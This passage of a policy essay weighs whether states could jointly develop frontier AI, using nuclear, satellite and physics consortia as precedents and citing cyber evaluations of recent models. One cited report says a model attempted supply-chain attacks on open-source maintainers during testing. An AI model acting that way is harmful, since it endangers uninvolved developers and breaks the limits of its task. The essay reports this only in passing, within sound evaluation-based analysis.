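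But the value these records describe is influence, which grows with sharing, unlike a military advantage that sharing removes. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, so a country that stayed out would not receive American broadcasts or depend on an American-led network. The United States courted new members for the network to gain influence, but was most guarded about rockets because of their military use.

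The United States was also prepared to offer its main rival, the Soviet Union, a minority share in a communications network, but there is no sign that it considered offering rockets on similar terms. American officials asked the Soviet Union several times whether it wanted to discuss a joint satellite system, and the two sides met in Geneva in June 1964. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, had recommended meeting in June because talks with the Europeans would be far enough along by then to make "the risks of Soviet participation" minimal. The Soviet delegates objected that basing control on telephone traffic would give the Americans a majority, and the Soviet Union later founded a rival organisation.

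The claim that the United States could have acted alone also needs qualification. As Forethought explains, the likely alternative to Intelsat was a private monopoly owned by AT&T. AT&T had been planning a system of medium-altitude satellites with expensive ground stations, which would mainly have served rich countries and so brought Washington little of the influence it wanted. The joint system suited Washington's aims well, so choosing it was less generous than it looks. Still, Congress could have created COMSAT without requiring it to work with other nations, and AT&T's plans do not explain why Congress included that requirement.

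The United States also gave up less than the word "multilateral" suggests. It held a majority of the votes in the early years and a near-monopoly on launches, and it used its control over exports to discourage competing systems. The position paper notes that American bargaining power might never be greater than in those years. Hadshar and MacAskill could reasonably answer that these terms make Intelsat a realistic model, since a leading state might accept a joint AI project on similar ones. But such a deal would give the other members access to the technology without the means to build it. European governments accepted this for telephone links, but they soon began working on their own satellites and rockets. They would have stronger reasons to develop their own AI if they thought the leading state could use the technology to coerce them.

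### Other explanations for what was shared

In all three fields, the part with the stronger link to weapons stayed outside the consortium. This is stronger evidence for the objection than the absence of weapons from a list of successes, because it shows what governments did when they could pursue both kinds of technology. But the shared and unshared parts also differed in other ways. Reactors could bring commercial benefits as well as bombs, and some countries could already build small reactors alone. Inertial fusion was a less promising source of electricity than magnetic fusion. Commercial and military satellites had different technical requirements, and Holifield thought combining them would bring no operating advantage.

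A technology can also be missing from a consortium for reasons unrelated to its sensitivity. Rabi's proposal in Florence mentioned biology and computing as well as physics. CERN did not become a biology laboratory, but that does not show that biology was too dangerous to share. A search for military technologies related to a civilian consortium will usually find one that was not shared. A fairer test would list every related technology, including harmless ones, and check whether governments left out the military ones more often.

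The three comparisons are also not independent, because American Cold War policy shaped all of them, including the secrecy around inertial fusion. They are therefore weaker evidence than three unrelated cases would be. A different leading state, or the United States facing a different rival, might have kept different things out of the joint work.

The reasons people gave at the time are therefore more informative than the pattern. Webb said outright that the United States restricted rockets because they could deliver nuclear weapons. Rabi thought a reactor would have wrecked the joint laboratory, and two European governments said they would stay out of Intelsat if the American military took half of it. Rabi's prediction was never tested, but these people were deciding whether a consortium could work, and they thought CERN and Intelsat needed to leave the military part out.

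## The joint projects missing from the list

Governments have sometimes tried to share the kinds of technology that CERN, ITER and Intelsat left out. A fair search for such attempts needs selection criteria that don't depend on how they ended. The cases below all date from 1940 or later, and in each, two or more states ran or discussed a joint project to develop, make or own a technology that at least one of them thought could alter the military balance.

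This rule includes proposals that never moved beyond negotiation. It excludes treaties that only limit weapons, because agreeing not to build something is different from building it together. This section also includes two civilian failures, a European rocket and an American particle collider, to check whether the usual list simply omits projects that collapsed.

The cases also differ in what the partners shared. A state may get to use a technology, own part of it, or learn how to make it. Only know-how lets a partner carry on alone if the project ends, so a leading state has the most reason to guard it.

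### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan of 1946 was the most serious attempt to put a decisive technology under the joint control of rivals. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces it to a report that consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote for the State Department that March. The consultants thought that inspections alone could not stop a country from secretly making atomic bombs, so they proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant and do its own research, including on weapons. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would have most of them if the arrangement broke down.

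Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, changed the terms. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters, so that the Soviet Union could not block the punishment of violators. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium deposits and American ignorance of its progress, and that the plan would make it show both at once. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn.

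The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Under his plan, states would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each state would punish its own violators. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. When the American plan came to a vote in December 1946, ten countries supported it, and the abstentions of the Soviet Union and Poland amounted to a veto.

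Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more causes than were needed to produce it. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials saw no hurry to give theirs up because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. According to a history of non-proliferation in the magazine Asterisk, American intelligence still thought in 1949 that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, but it tested one within months. A party that overestimates its lead will also overestimate how well it would do without an agreement, so it will ask too much of its partners.

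Inspection was the other obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without Stalin seeing it as a threat to his state's existence. Coe and Vaynman found the same dilemma in other arms negotiations, which supports the objection. But growing disputes over Europe and Iran also hurt the plan, as did a negotiator whom Truman had chosen largely to please Congress. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved it.

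This history partly counts against the objection, because influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving up its monopoly. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came to support a cooperative approach in late 1945 after finding that the bomb didn't help him in negotiations with the Soviets. A technology's military value does not always stop its owner from offering to share it, though it may affect the terms.

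### Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States had already built the bomb together, with help from Canada. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, Roosevelt and Churchill said they expected to finish sooner by pooling people and resources, and thought it wasteful to build large plants on both sides of the Atlantic in wartime. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing on information about it.

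Even then, the two countries shared less as the work came closer to production. Members of a joint committee could discuss everything, and scientists could exchange results with those working on the same problem in the other country. But the countries would share information about designing and running large plants only under special arrangements, when it was needed to finish the bomb quickly. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would get after the war.

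In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials had to ask the British for a photocopy of the agreement because they had no authenticated text of their own.

A new promise of "full and effective cooperation" followed in November 1945, but the two governments disagreed about what it meant. Arneson describes the dispute in a State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Britain wanted help with its own plutonium reactors, but Truman replied that he had meant only basic science. American officials also hesitated to help build such reactors in a country that would be so vulnerable in another war. In August 1946 the Atomic Energy Act ended most technical cooperation. The arrest of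 Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, helped the act pass.

The United States cut off Britain, its closest ally, within about a year of using the bomb they had built together. It reopened talks in November 1947 because it needed uranium. The two countries had been splitting new ore equally under an interim deal, and Britain was accumulating more than it could use while the American programme ran short. The settlement of January 1948 gave the United States most of the available ore, and the partners agreed on nine areas for exchanging information. Arneson admits that the Americans interpreted the agreement more strictly than the British wanted.

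In 1949 American officials offered to make bombs available to Britain if it cut back its own programme. The British government refused to depend on another country for such an important weapon. It proposed a compromise, but the Americans dropped the idea after British authorities arrested Klaus Fuchs in February 1950. Fuchs had passed secrets to the Soviet Union from inside the wartime project.

Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Congress then amended the law to let the United States share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own, which in practice meant Britain. The two countries signed their Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. Britain bought a complete submarine reactor, and over the next two decades it exchanged about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium for American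 tritium and highly enriched uranium. It also came to rely on American missiles. *Deterrence*, by CVCE, a research centre on European integration, describes how Britain abandoned its own Blue Streak missile and, in December 1962, settled on American Polaris missiles.

The US–UK Mutual Defense Agreement is still in force. The two governments have removed the end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment, according to *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), a notice from the nuclear experts of the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM).

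The 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement is the best example of states sharing a decisive technology. However, Britain had to build a hydrogen bomb before the United States would help it build better ones. By then the Americans were giving away a smaller advantage, as the relative-gains argument would predict. The agreement is a much less encouraging precedent for a country that hopes a consortium will spare it the expense of catching up.

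Other American allies received less. The 1959 agreement with West Germany, printed in the UN Treaty Series (1960), allowed the country to receive some non-nuclear parts of weapons systems for training and readiness, but no atomic weapons or nuclear material. In 1996 The Independent reported a secret pact under which France and the United States would exchange information to maintain their arsenals. British sources told the paper that the French arrangement would never be as deep as Britain's.

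### An ally that became a rival

The Soviet Union also shared nuclear know-how with an ally. In October 1957 it promised China technical data and a sample atomic bomb, and Soviet specialists helped design a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. As relations deteriorated, Moscow told the Chinese in June 1959 that it would not send the bomb, and a year later it recalled its specialists.

China finished the plant on its own and tested a bomb in October 1964. By the end of the decade, Chinese and Soviet troops were fighting on their border. The Soviet Union could stop sending help but could not take back what Chinese engineers had already learned. The British case had ended similarly in 1946, except that the two countries remained allies.

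### A European bomb and a NATO fleet

France, West Germany and Italy tried to go further than the United States would, starting with cooperation on conventional weapons. In January 1957 a German delegation visited French research sites. The Germans were especially interested in anti-aircraft missiles, a new tank and anti-tank weapons, according to a declassified report held by the National Security Archive. That August, when British and American diplomats were becoming uneasy about the arrangements, Isenbergh (1957) sent Washington a report on them in *Letter from Max Isenbergh, Special Assistant for Atomic Energy, to Robert Schaetzel*.

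In November 1957 the three defence ministers secretly extended the partnership to military uses of nuclear energy. In April 1958 they agreed to finance an enrichment plant in France, with France and West Germany paying 45% each and Italy 10%. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but this did not clearly rule out paying for work abroad. Newspapers did report on the partnership's conventional weapons work. N.Z. Press Association's *France, Germany, Italy End Defence Talks*, about a meeting in Bonn in January 1958, mentions joint research into tanks and aircraft.

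Charles de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958 and ended the nuclear cooperation within weeks. He wanted a bomb under French control, and France built the enrichment plant alone. Some officials may have kept hoping for a joint program. The Wilson Center archive's description of *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister of Defense Andreotti* (1960) mentions progress reports and future objectives for "co-owned nuclear weapons." But the three countries were still cooperating on conventional arms, and it is unclear from the description how much nuclear work, if any, continued.

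The partners were allies with a common enemy, and each had something to contribute. But the plan collapsed because the member closest to having a bomb decided it would rather have one alone.

The United States first proposed the Multilateral Force to its NATO allies in December 1960. By 1963 American planners had in mind a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. The participating countries would own the fleet jointly, and each ship's crew would include at least three nationalities. The main purpose was to give West Germany a part in nuclear defence without giving it a bomb. Time's *The Allies After Nassau* reports that Konrad Adenauer, the German chancellor, feared second-class status in the alliance if his country had neither nuclear weapons nor a say in their use.

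The allies would have owned missiles that they could not fire without American consent. This made the force less valuable to governments that doubted American promises, but the United States was unwilling to give up its veto. According to CVCE, de Gaulle opposed the idea completely. Britain refused to put its nuclear weapons under joint command, as a European parliamentary assembly had proposed, because it could not then have guaranteed a quick decision to use them.

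A mixed NATO crew served on an American destroyer in 1964 and 1965, and the experiment worked well enough at sea. By the time it ended, President Johnson had stopped pressing his allies to accept the proposed fleet, which was never built.

European nuclear cooperation still stops well short of joint ownership. In July 2026 Germany agreed that its conventional forces would take part in a French nuclear exercise, according to the South China Morning Post's *France and Germany reach nuclear deal*. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Bundeswehr will take part in French nuclear exercises* describes this as part of a plan to extend French nuclear protection to Germany and other willing partners. Such protection gives an ally some of the benefit of a nuclear weapon without the weapon itself or the means to make one.

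### Urenco and the stolen designs

Urenco is the case most like an ordinary consortium. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo, which created the framework for it, in March 1970. The company enriches uranium for power stations in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. The governments knew that centrifuges could also make material for a bomb, since the Dutch and the Germans had kept their centrifuge research secret from 1960 at American request.

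All three countries had their own centrifuge programmes, so each would get something in return for sharing its designs. They pooled their know-how, divided ownership into equal thirds and set up a committee of governments to supervise the company. They also agreed that the joint work would not help any state to acquire nuclear weapons. The three countries successfully shared a technology with serious military uses, on unusually equal terms, and Urenco is still one of the world's main suppliers of enriched uranium.

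Urenco's safeguards did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, from stealing centrifuge designs. Khan began working for a Dutch subcontractor of the project in 1972, where he had access to the designs and helped translate German technical documents. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied designs and a list of suppliers. He later ran the country's enrichment programme, and his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

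The three governments had worried about what they might do with the technology themselves, but the leak came through a contractor's employee. A larger consortium has more such employees, and every member has to rely on the others' security checks. Khan might also have got into a purely national Dutch programme, but he would have had a harder time getting the German designs, which he saw because the partners had pooled their work.

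Urenco's owners later became more careful. Enrichment plants in France and the United States received centrifuges based on its designs as "black boxes", which the operators could run without learning how to make them. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes an account of non-proliferation policy that recommends multinational fuel plants of this kind, in which the technology's owner does not share it with its partners. Such a plant can spread the benefits of a dangerous technology fairly safely, but its members must accept permanent dependence on a supplier.

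### Two civilian failures

The usual list of successful consortia also omits civilian projects that went badly. One was ELDO, the rocket organisation that Britain threatened to leave in 1966. Its founders had signed a convention in 1962 and divided the work. Britain built the first stage from its cancelled Blue Streak missile, France built the second, West Germany built the third, and Australia provided the launch site. Each government controlled its own contractors, and ELDO's small secretariat had little power to make the parts work together.

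The first stage performed well, but the complete rocket never put a satellite into orbit. The members cancelled the programme in 1973 after another failed launch, and ELDO became part of the European Space Agency two years later. ELDO is not a purely civilian case, because its first stage, Britain's Blue Streak, began as a missile. But Britain had already decided that the missile was too vulnerable to be a good weapon before ELDO adopted it, and the members quarrelled mainly about money and management.

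The Superconducting Super Collider failed before it had a real consortium. President Reagan approved it in 1987 as an American project that would put the country back in the lead in particle physics. As the estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, officials sought about $1.7 billion from foreign partners. Japan, their main hope, never committed, and India offered $50 million. Other governments had little reason to pay for a machine that the Americans had already designed and sited in Texas, especially when Europeans were planning a rival at CERN. Congress cancelled the collider in October 1993, after the United States had spent about $2 billion on it. The country later contributed to the European machine.

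These two failures make survivorship bias, in the strict sense, a fair complaint about the usual list, since someone who reads only about CERN would not learn how easily a similar project can fail. They don't show whether states can share a decisive weapon, but they do show that poor management and late invitations can ruin any joint project, so some of the military failures may have had little to do with military value.

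### What the cases have in common

The table labels partners as allies or rivals based on their relations when the project began. "Know-how" means that at least some partners learned to make important parts of the technology. The table also includes one proposal not yet described, President Reagan's offer to share his planned missile defences with the Soviet Union.

| Project | Partners | Relationship | Military value | What they shared | Outcome |
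|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime atomic project, 1943–46 | US, UK, Canada | Allies | Decisive | Much know-how, less on production | Built the bomb; US ended most sharing |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | US, USSR and other UN members | Rivals | Decisive | Nothing; joint ownership proposed | Failed in negotiation |
| Soviet nuclear aid, 1957–60 | USSR, China | Allies | Decisive | Know-how, but no sample bomb | USSR withdrew |
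| Joint nuclear plan, 1957–58 | France, West Germany, Italy | Allies | Decisive | Little or nothing; joint plant agreed | France withdrew |
| Mutual Defence Agreement, 1958– | US, UK | Allies | Decisive | Know-how, materials, equipment | Still in force |
| Multilateral Force, 1960–65 | US and other NATO members | Allies | Decisive | A trial crew; joint ownership proposed | Never built |
| Urenco, 1970– | UK, Netherlands, West Germany | Allies | High; can make bomb material | Know-how and ownership | Still operating; designs stolen |
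| Missile-defence offer, 1980s | US, USSR | Rivals | Decisive if it worked | Nothing | Soviet leaders did not believe it |
| ELDO, 1962–75 | Six European states, Australia | Allies | Limited | Costs and separate rocket stages | Never reached orbit |
| Super Collider, 1987–93 | US, with others invited | Mostly allies | None | Small pledges | Cancelled |

Six of the military cases involved allies, who shared know-how in four of them. In two of those four, the leading state later cut its partner off. The other two are still running after more than half a century. In both cases between rivals, the partners shared no know-how.

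Allies usually shared unequally. The United States led in its partnerships with Britain, and the Soviet Union led in its partnership with China. Urenco was more equal, probably because its founders had comparable programmes. This fits the earlier argument that a state has less reason to refuse a joint project when it is less sure of winning alone.

Reagan's offer shows how much joint projects between rivals differ from those between allies. He announced his plan for defences against nuclear missiles in 1983, and at the 1986 Reykjavik summit he told Mikhail Gorbachev that the United States would share them. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously from a country that would not even share equipment for dairies. Reagan seems to have been sincere, but the Soviet Union could not count on his successors, or on Congress, to keep the promise.

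### Rivals who agreed on limits

Rivals have done much better when they did not have to build anything together. The United States and the Soviet Union worked closely on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in what Asterisk describes as a tacit partnership to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might be able to make nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine states have them today.

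The treaty did not achieve this alone. Asterisk compares it in its early years to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. It became stronger after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, as suppliers tightened export controls and each superpower put pressure on its own allies. The treaty is almost the opposite of a joint project, since its nuclear members promised not to help others acquire the bomb. The Multilateral Force had been an obstacle to the treaty because Moscow feared that a jointly owned fleet would bring West Germany too close to control of nuclear weapons.

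In *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, contrasts the failure of the Baruch Plan with the later SALT agreements on nuclear arsenals. It says the agreements show that even bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. That seems right, but the range of precedents is narrow. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find that only one multilateral approach to powerful military technologies has a strong record, which is non-proliferation combined with rules on use. They know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of such a technology without having a ready substitute.

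In an excerpt in the BlueDot Impact collection, the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that states keep to weapons bans mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. A country that catches its rival breaking a limit can start building again, but it has no similar remedy if a joint project has taught the rival how to make the weapon.

The United States and the Soviet Union did eventually let each other's scientists work close to their nuclear devices. In 1974 they signed a treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to check the size of an explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. They estimated the size of each explosion from how fast its shock wave crushed a cable buried near the device. The two countries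 then agreed on new inspection rules, which let the host block signals that might reveal the bomb's design, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

The experiment required rivals to develop procedures together and to trust equipment placed beside a live weapon. But the method they produced together was for measuring bombs, and they took care that neither side learned from it how to build a better one.

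After the Cold War, American laboratories worked with Russian and Chinese ones to protect nuclear material from theft. The exchange with China ran from 1994 to 1999. Scientists from both countries built a model storage facility in Beijing. The Americans supplied security cameras, metal detectors and a barcode system, and the Chinese supplied the building and the radiation detectors. The scientists discussed methods in general terms and avoided weapon designs, and officials on both sides approved the topics beforehand.

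Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought exchanges with China were riskier than those with Russia because the Chinese programme was less advanced and would gain more from whatever it learned. His concern is an example of the relative-gains problem. The exchange programme with China ended after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of using laboratory contacts to steal nuclear secrets. Experts have since discredited many of the committee's main claims, but too late to prevent the political damage.

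### Looking for a counterexample

A single case of rivals building a decisive technology together would be strong evidence against the pattern, because one such success outweighed two failures in the earlier invented example. The best candidate falls outside the period the table covers. In the 1920s, Germany and the Soviet Union secretly ran a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school near Kazan and a test site for poison gas on the Volga. The Treaty of Versailles had banned Germany from having military aircraft, tanks or poison gas. The arrangement let German officers train out of sight of inspectors, and the Red Army gained German expertise in return.

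The two governments deeply distrusted each other's politics, and the German army had helped to suppress communist uprisings at home. But together they tested weapons that both expected to matter in the next war. Both also saw Poland as an enemy and resented the powers that had won the First World War, and neither could attack the other soon. They closed the sites in 1933, after Hitler took power, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

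Whether this counts as cooperation between rivals depends on how one describes Germany and the Soviet Union in 1925. It is at least a serious exception, and it suggests that states excluded from a technology by stronger powers may develop it together despite their differences. Neither partner had a clear lead, so the case does not show that a state with one would do the same.

Later candidates are weaker. American and Soviet engineers together designed a docking system for a joint 1975 space flight, and the United States and Russia have run the International Space Station with other partners since the 1990s. Docking has some military potential, but neither government expected these spacecraft to shift the balance of power. In 1992 American and Russian scientists began planning RAMOS, a pair of satellites that would watch for missile launches. RAMOS was closer to core military work, but it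 began when the two countries hoped to stop being rivals. The United States cancelled it in 2004, before either satellite flew.

### How the table could mislead

These cases are still hand-picked, even with a stated rule, because someone had to decide which proposals were serious. Secret projects that failed early may also have left few traces. Eight or so military cases are too few for reliable percentages. They are also not independent, since most involve nuclear weapons, the United States takes part in five of the eight, and the two between rivals involve the same pair.

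The emphasis on nuclear weapons may make allies look less generous than they are. In September 1940 a British delegation took the cavity magnetron, the device that made compact and powerful radar possible, to the United States, which had not yet entered the war but could manufacture it on a much larger scale than Britain. In March 1946 the two countries signed a secret agreement to share intercepted communications and codebreaking methods, five months before the Atomic Energy Act halted their atomic cooperation. The agreement grew into the Five Eyes alliance and has never been interrupted in the same way.

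One possible reason is that the British still had codebreaking skills and listening stations that the Americans wanted, whereas in atomic work most of the useful information would have gone from the United States to Britain. If so, a partner's contribution matters as much as the technology's military value, at least among allies.

Some countries are also hard to code as allies or rivals. The Soviet Union had fought on the American side until a year before the Baruch Plan, and China was a Soviet ally for only part of the time it received help. Labeling countries by how their relations turned out will make the pattern look stronger than it did to the negotiators. Coding the partners' relations from what officials wrote at the time would be safer.

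## Whether frontier AI is a militarily decisive technology

Most of the failed military projects involved nuclear weapons, so they count against a joint AI project only if frontier AI is more like a nuclear weapon than a communications satellite. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions under which artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would put its first owner in a decisive military position. Military capability would have to leap forward very quickly, because rivals could match or interrupt slow progress. The system would also have to overcome existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation.

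The second condition is hard to meet because Katzke and Futerman have the United States, China and Russia in mind, and all three have nuclear weapons. A country without them is easier to coerce, so AI could become decisive against some states long before it was decisive against China.

### What the cyber tests found

The best public numbers concern cyberattacks, and many come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this model, made by the American company Anthropic, succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged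 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

A newer version of Mythos Preview did better within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the same simulated attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in three of ten attempts.

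AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. The figures for these two models are very uncertain because only six of the test tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solve nearly all of them.

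These simulations were easier than a real attack. The networks were small and had no active defenders, and the models began with access to them and weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

OpenAI has since made a stronger claim about its own model. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI has a commercial reason to advertise how powerful its product is, but the classification also led it to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict access to the model's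 most advanced cyber capabilities.

Outside testing confirms the improvement but leaves its extent less clear. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. In separate tests, OpenAI's own assessors did report success against a hardened browser and operating system, though the two groups may have defined "hardened" differently.

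### From cyberattack to coercion

A state that can break into many networks can't necessarily coerce a rival. The rival can use similar models to find and repair flaws in its own networks, and AISI expects frontier AI to strengthen defenders as well as attackers. Cyber threats are also hard to make credible, because a state that shows what it can do helps its target fix the weakness, whereas a nuclear test leaves the target as vulnerable as before.

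Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This is decent evidence against the more alarming predictions about public release. It is weaker evidence that frontier AI would not be decisive in war, because a government could use a model without a commercial product's safeguards and would probably save its best attacks for a crisis.

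Of AI's possible military uses, AISI's figures cover only cyber operations, and any of the others could matter more. Forethought raises the possibility that AI will favour defence, or that strong defences will arrive before strong offensive systems. In either case, states might be more willing to share AI, and it might not let its owner coerce anyone even if it were very important militarily.

### How long a lead would last

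A decisive lead in AI matters only while it lasts, and leads have so far been short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the most capable closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In July 2026 the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

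The followers' lag shrank, but progress also became faster, and a rough calculation from AISI's growth estimates and measured lags suggests that the followers got no closer in capability. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 8 months, a lag of six to ten months means the leading models can handle tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the followers can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means a ratio of about 1.8 to 2.8.

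The lag may also grow again. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the leaps in capability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a later joint assessment, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability. Comparisons of public models also leave out any models that governments or companies keep secret.

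The argument for a lasting lead depends on AI speeding up its own development. Suppose a follower stays six months behind the leader on the same path. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. Now suppose AI does more and more of the research, so that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before. With the same six-month gap, the leader is twice as capable as the follower after six months, 3.6 times as capable after about 13 months, and 8.5 times as capable after about 16.

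Katzke and Futerman mention this kind of feedback as one way a decisive advantage could arise, without claiming that it will. The feedback would be hard to sustain, because research also needs chips, electricity and experiments, which may not speed up at the same rate. Once progress slowed, the follower would reach the same level six months later. The lead would become permanent only if the leader used its brief superiority to stop the follower, for example by sabotaging its data centres or cutting off its chip supply.

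Theft could end the lead sooner. A rival that copied a finished model would get the results of years of research without repeating the work, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any security measures could reliably prevent such theft. But the rival would still need enough chips to run many copies of the model, so a leader with far more chips might keep an advantage.

### A general-purpose technology

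Forethought's premise that people will use AGI mainly for commerce is plausible. Private companies lead the field and own nearly all the specialised chips, and Forethought cites estimates that put the AI market at over $600 billion, compared with about $23 billion for satellite communications. But the size of the civilian market doesn't show how much military uses matter. The same model can write software for a bank and look for flaws in an enemy's air defences, and the second use could worry governments more even if it brought in almost no revenue.

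The commercial premise supports Forethought's case more strongly when combined with a claim about speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned buildings and working practices around them.

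Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe had applied similar reasoning to armed forces in a 2023 article on electricity. They expect the military effects of a general-purpose technology to be broad and delayed, and to favour countries with a strong industrial base. Katzke and Futerman accept this if AI progress is gradual. In that case, they say, a state could stay competitive without being at the technological frontier, and no leader would pull far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage.

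If they are right, AI should be easier to share than nuclear weapons. A partner that received a model from a joint laboratory would still need years to train soldiers, change procedures and build suitable equipment, so the leader would give away only a small part of its advantage.

The slow-diffusion view is weak for military uses that need very little adoption. An army has to reorganise before it can fight with thousands of autonomous drones, but a small intelligence unit can start looking for security flaws as soon as it has a capable model. The cyber results of 2026 fit the view badly. They don't refute it, since finding flaws quickly is far from enough to win a war, but they suggest that some military uses of AI will arrive much sooner than others.

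### What governments appear to believe

Governments act on what they expect AI to do, and their expectations show in what they restrict, give away and agree to discuss.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, citing their military uses. It extended the restrictions in November 2026. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, companies now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless they are headquartered in the United States. The aim is to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in other countries. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

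In the same week, President Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. No American president offered the Soviet Union older nuclear weapons. Washington seems to want to stay ahead in chips without permanently denying them to China, as one would expect if it saw AI as a source of growing power but not yet as a decisive weapon. Trump may also have had commercial reasons for allowing the sales, or may have wanted a friendly summit.

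China's government encourages the sharing of AI models. In July, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), President Xi urged other countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities. China's World AI Cooperation Organization brought together 29 countries that month. China would probably not encourage its companies to publish their best models if it thought those models could win a war. But the published models trail the frontier, so releasing them gives China's main rival little it doesn't already have. China's motive may be influence, as Washington's was with Intelsat.

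The two governments have also begun to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the announcement in September. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and China's statement calls the talks an AI dialogue. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments said they would discuss risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The announced terms do not include building anything together.

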